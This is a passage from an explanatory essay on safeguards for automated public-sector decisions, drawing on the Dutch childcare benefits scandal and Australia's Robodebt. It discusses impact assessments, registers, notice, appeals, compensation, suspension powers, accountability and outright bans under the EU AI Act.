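The model caused only part of the harm. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them. The authority also read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove a small share of the costs might have to repay the entire year's benefit. Over several years, this often came to tens of thousands of euros. An official who correctly found that a €200 payment was missing could therefore ruin a family by following the rules.

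Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000. Warnings were ineffective here too. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of a group of parents and called for compensation, and a lawyer inside the authority reached a similar conclusion, but its leaders did not act on her advice. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, so even parents who appealed to that court usually lost.

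Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing for documents. The tax authority stopped using the model in 2020. That December, a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021. The legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester, whose research Carney draws on, blames such failures in several countries on weak democratic scrutiny before launch, secrecy afterwards, complicated appeals and a lack of legal aid.

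### Impact assessments and public registers

In an impact assessment, an agency looks for what could go wrong before anyone's income depends on the system. This can catch an unlawful or senseless rule, which a reviewer has to accept. The departments behind Robodebt already held data showing that many claimants' earnings were unstable. Comparing averaged income with real payslips in a few hundred closed files would have exposed the false debts before any letters went out.

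The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended checks at this stage. Proposals for new policies should state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. Agencies should document the assumptions behind expected savings, and consult front-line staff and advocacy groups. In the EU, Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies, and some private deployers such as lenders, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Unlike Green's proposal, Article 27 does not require anyone to approve the assessment.

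The weakness of such assessments is that the people who want the system usually write them. In an opinion piece on US public agencies, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) warns that policymakers ask whether someone did an assessment and whether a person can intervene, but not whether that person is in a position to notice a failure. An assessment should therefore include results from tests of the reviewers, and someone outside the project should check it.

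A public register lists an agency's systems, with the purpose of each and the data it uses. Reviewers know only the system they work with, but a journalist or welfare adviser who reads the register may discover that three agencies rely on the same faulty score. The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in 2022. Australian agencies must publish statements about their use of AI, but Carney reports that these have no standard form or common website and that compliance is patchy.

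Publishing fraud rules sometimes helps people evade them, as agencies often object, but knowing that the department averaged annual income would not have helped anyone cheat. Where people could exploit a rule, the agency can publish the system's purpose, data and error rates and show the exact thresholds only to an independent auditor. Carney would go further and give people access to the code on request.

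### Notice and reasons

Notifying the affected person brings in the one who knows most about the case. The woman in the averaging example knows when she lost her job, but she cannot correct a calculation she has never heard of. Notification also lets people compare experiences and see a pattern that is not visible in any single file, as Australians did in the #NotMyDebt campaign.

From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when computer programs make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Carney notes that these disclosures might reveal that a program exists but not how it works. Few people who receive a letter from the benefits office will have read its privacy policy, so the letter is a better place for the notice.

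The letter must also give reasons that its reader can contest. Robodebt letters did not explain the basis for the debt, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*. If the letter had said "You earned A$13,000 last year, so we assumed that you earned A$500 in every fortnight", the woman would have seen exactly what was wrong and could have replied with her last payslip. A vague reason such as "Our records show a discrepancy" would not have helped her.

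A reviewer can also catch such an error, but only if the payslip is already in the file. Giving reasons also makes it harder for an agency to keep an indefensible rule, because it has to state the rule plainly in thousands of letters.

### An appeal that starts again

An appeal adds little if the official hearing it starts from the AI's score and looks for a reason to disagree. The official should start from the evidence, and the agency should have to prove the debt as if nobody had calculated it before. The official should also be free to question the rule, as the Australian tribunal did when it found the legal fault that the department's own process had left in place.

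The tribunal's rulings helped only the people who appealed. Carney calculates that about one in 2,000 Robodebt decisions reached the tribunal, or roughly 400 of the 794,000 false debts. People had to go through two internal reviews before they could appeal, although the law required only one.

A successful appeal should therefore lead the agency to look for everyone in the same position. Australia has moved in this direction since 2024. A new tribunal can publish important rulings and refer systemic problems to ministers, departments and an advisory council, and departments have three months to report what they have done. Robodebt could raise 20,000 debts a week, and at that rate a department could send out another 260,000 false debts before its report was due. Pausing similar decisions as soon as the tribunal makes the referral would be safer.

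### Compensation

Reviewers can stop a wrong decision, but they can't make up for one after someone has lost their home because of it. Repaying the money is not enough, because a person billed for a debt they didn't owe may have borrowed at high interest, lost work or become ill.

SBS News reports that in June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 Robodebt claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. This is in addition to an earlier A$112 million settlement. The payments are due before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, so some people will have waited more than ten years. Parliament also had to pass a law in September to exempt the money from benefit income tests, which could otherwise have reduced recipients' benefits.

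Having to pay compensation should make an agency more careful, but the effect is weak when payment comes a decade later. Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, and taxpayers bear that cost, including the people who received the letters. A standing scheme could instead pay fixed sums soon after a wrongful suspension, from the budget of the department that ordered it. Managers would then have a reason to care about errors while they can still fix them. People whose losses exceed the fixed sum should be able to claim more.

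### Incident reports and the power to suspend

Incident reports let other offices and agencies that use the same product learn of a fault that one reviewer has corrected in a single case. The EU's reporting duty covers serious incidents, but an agency should also record near misses, such as a wrong suspension that a reviewer stopped before it took effect. Reports should reach a body outside the agency. The Australian royal commission recommended such a body, with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical faults, fairness and ease of use.

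A later Australian failure shows why individual complaints are not enough. Carney describes an automated system that cancelled the payments of unemployed people who had not met certain conditions. From April 2022, the system no longer matched the law. The tribunal did not detect the problem, and the responsible department paused cancellations only after a long delay. Someone assigned to check the software against each change in the law could have caught the problem in the first week.

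Someone must have the authority to stop the system. During Robodebt, the officials with that authority also had savings targets to meet, and the scheme stopped only after a court challenge. The authority should belong to a named person who loses nothing by using it, and clear events should trigger its use, such as a ruling against the system's main rule.

That authority is of little use without a fallback. When British courts criticised how Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, treated irregular earnings, the government resisted redesigning the system, arguing that it would cost too much. Carney describes this as a "too big to fail" argument. An agency should rehearse a shutdown before launch and decide who will do the work by hand. Suspending fraud flags is easy because payments continue. If the software calculates everyone's entitlement, the agency might pay last month's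 amount until it has fixed the fault. Stopping everything can also do harm, so the agency should stop refusals and debt notices first and let approvals go ahead where it can.

### Accountability or a human in the loop

Financial regulators have begun to question whether case-by-case review is the right safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, think it is more important to retain overall accountability than to have a person review each case.

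This view makes sense for much of what banks do. A fraud filter may screen millions of card payments a day, too many for people to approve one by one. UK rules already make named senior managers answerable for particular parts of a bank. Such a manager can pay for better testing, change a threshold or withdraw the model, but a clerk who reviews alerts cannot.

Accountability works mostly after the harm, and only if someone can discover the harm and impose a penalty, as bank supervisors can by demanding records and issuing fines. Robodebt lasted more than four years even though ministers and senior officials were formally accountable for it from the start. A customer who is wrongly refused a mortgage may lose the house long before any executive is held accountable.

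Spatola fears that institutions will keep accountability "in name" while their staff lose the practical ability to exercise judgement. He reports from his own research that people who relied on an AI's direct answers later became worse at noticing even obvious errors. If so, an accountable executive still has to know what the reviewers are missing. Executive accountability and good monitoring may be enough for a blocked card payment that a phone call can restore. For the mortgage, the bank also needs a competent person to look at the application before refusing it.

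### Uses to ban outright

Some critics argue that no combination of controls makes certain uses acceptable. Green's examples include facial recognition by police and predictive policing, which uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. In his view, greater accuracy would not make these uses just. A camera network that never misidentified anyone would be better at tracking people on their way to a protest, a clinic or a mosque.

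Bans are also easier to enforce than duties to use a system well. An inspector can check whether a police force has facial recognition more easily than whether its officers scrutinise every match. In 2021 a coalition of 62 civil society organisations asked the EU to set such limits on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, criminal risk assessments, and uses in migration and border control. The AI Act adopted some of these limits. It bans social scoring and predictions of crime based solely on profiling, and restricts live facial recognition by police, with exceptions. It permits most of the migration uses but classifies them as high-risk.

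Banning a system may leave people with a worse alternative. Judges in the Utah trial required cash bail more often than the score recommended, so banning the score would have left defendants with the harsher decisions. A ban based on poor accuracy can also become outdated as the technology improves. Outright bans therefore suit uses that would be wrong even if the system made no errors. If the objection is to the error rate, an agency should have to meet a strict standard before launch, and a temporary ban can apply until it does.

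Lawmakers also need to define carefully what they ban or regulate. The AI Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so neither its bans nor its oversight duties would have applied to a scheme like Robodebt.
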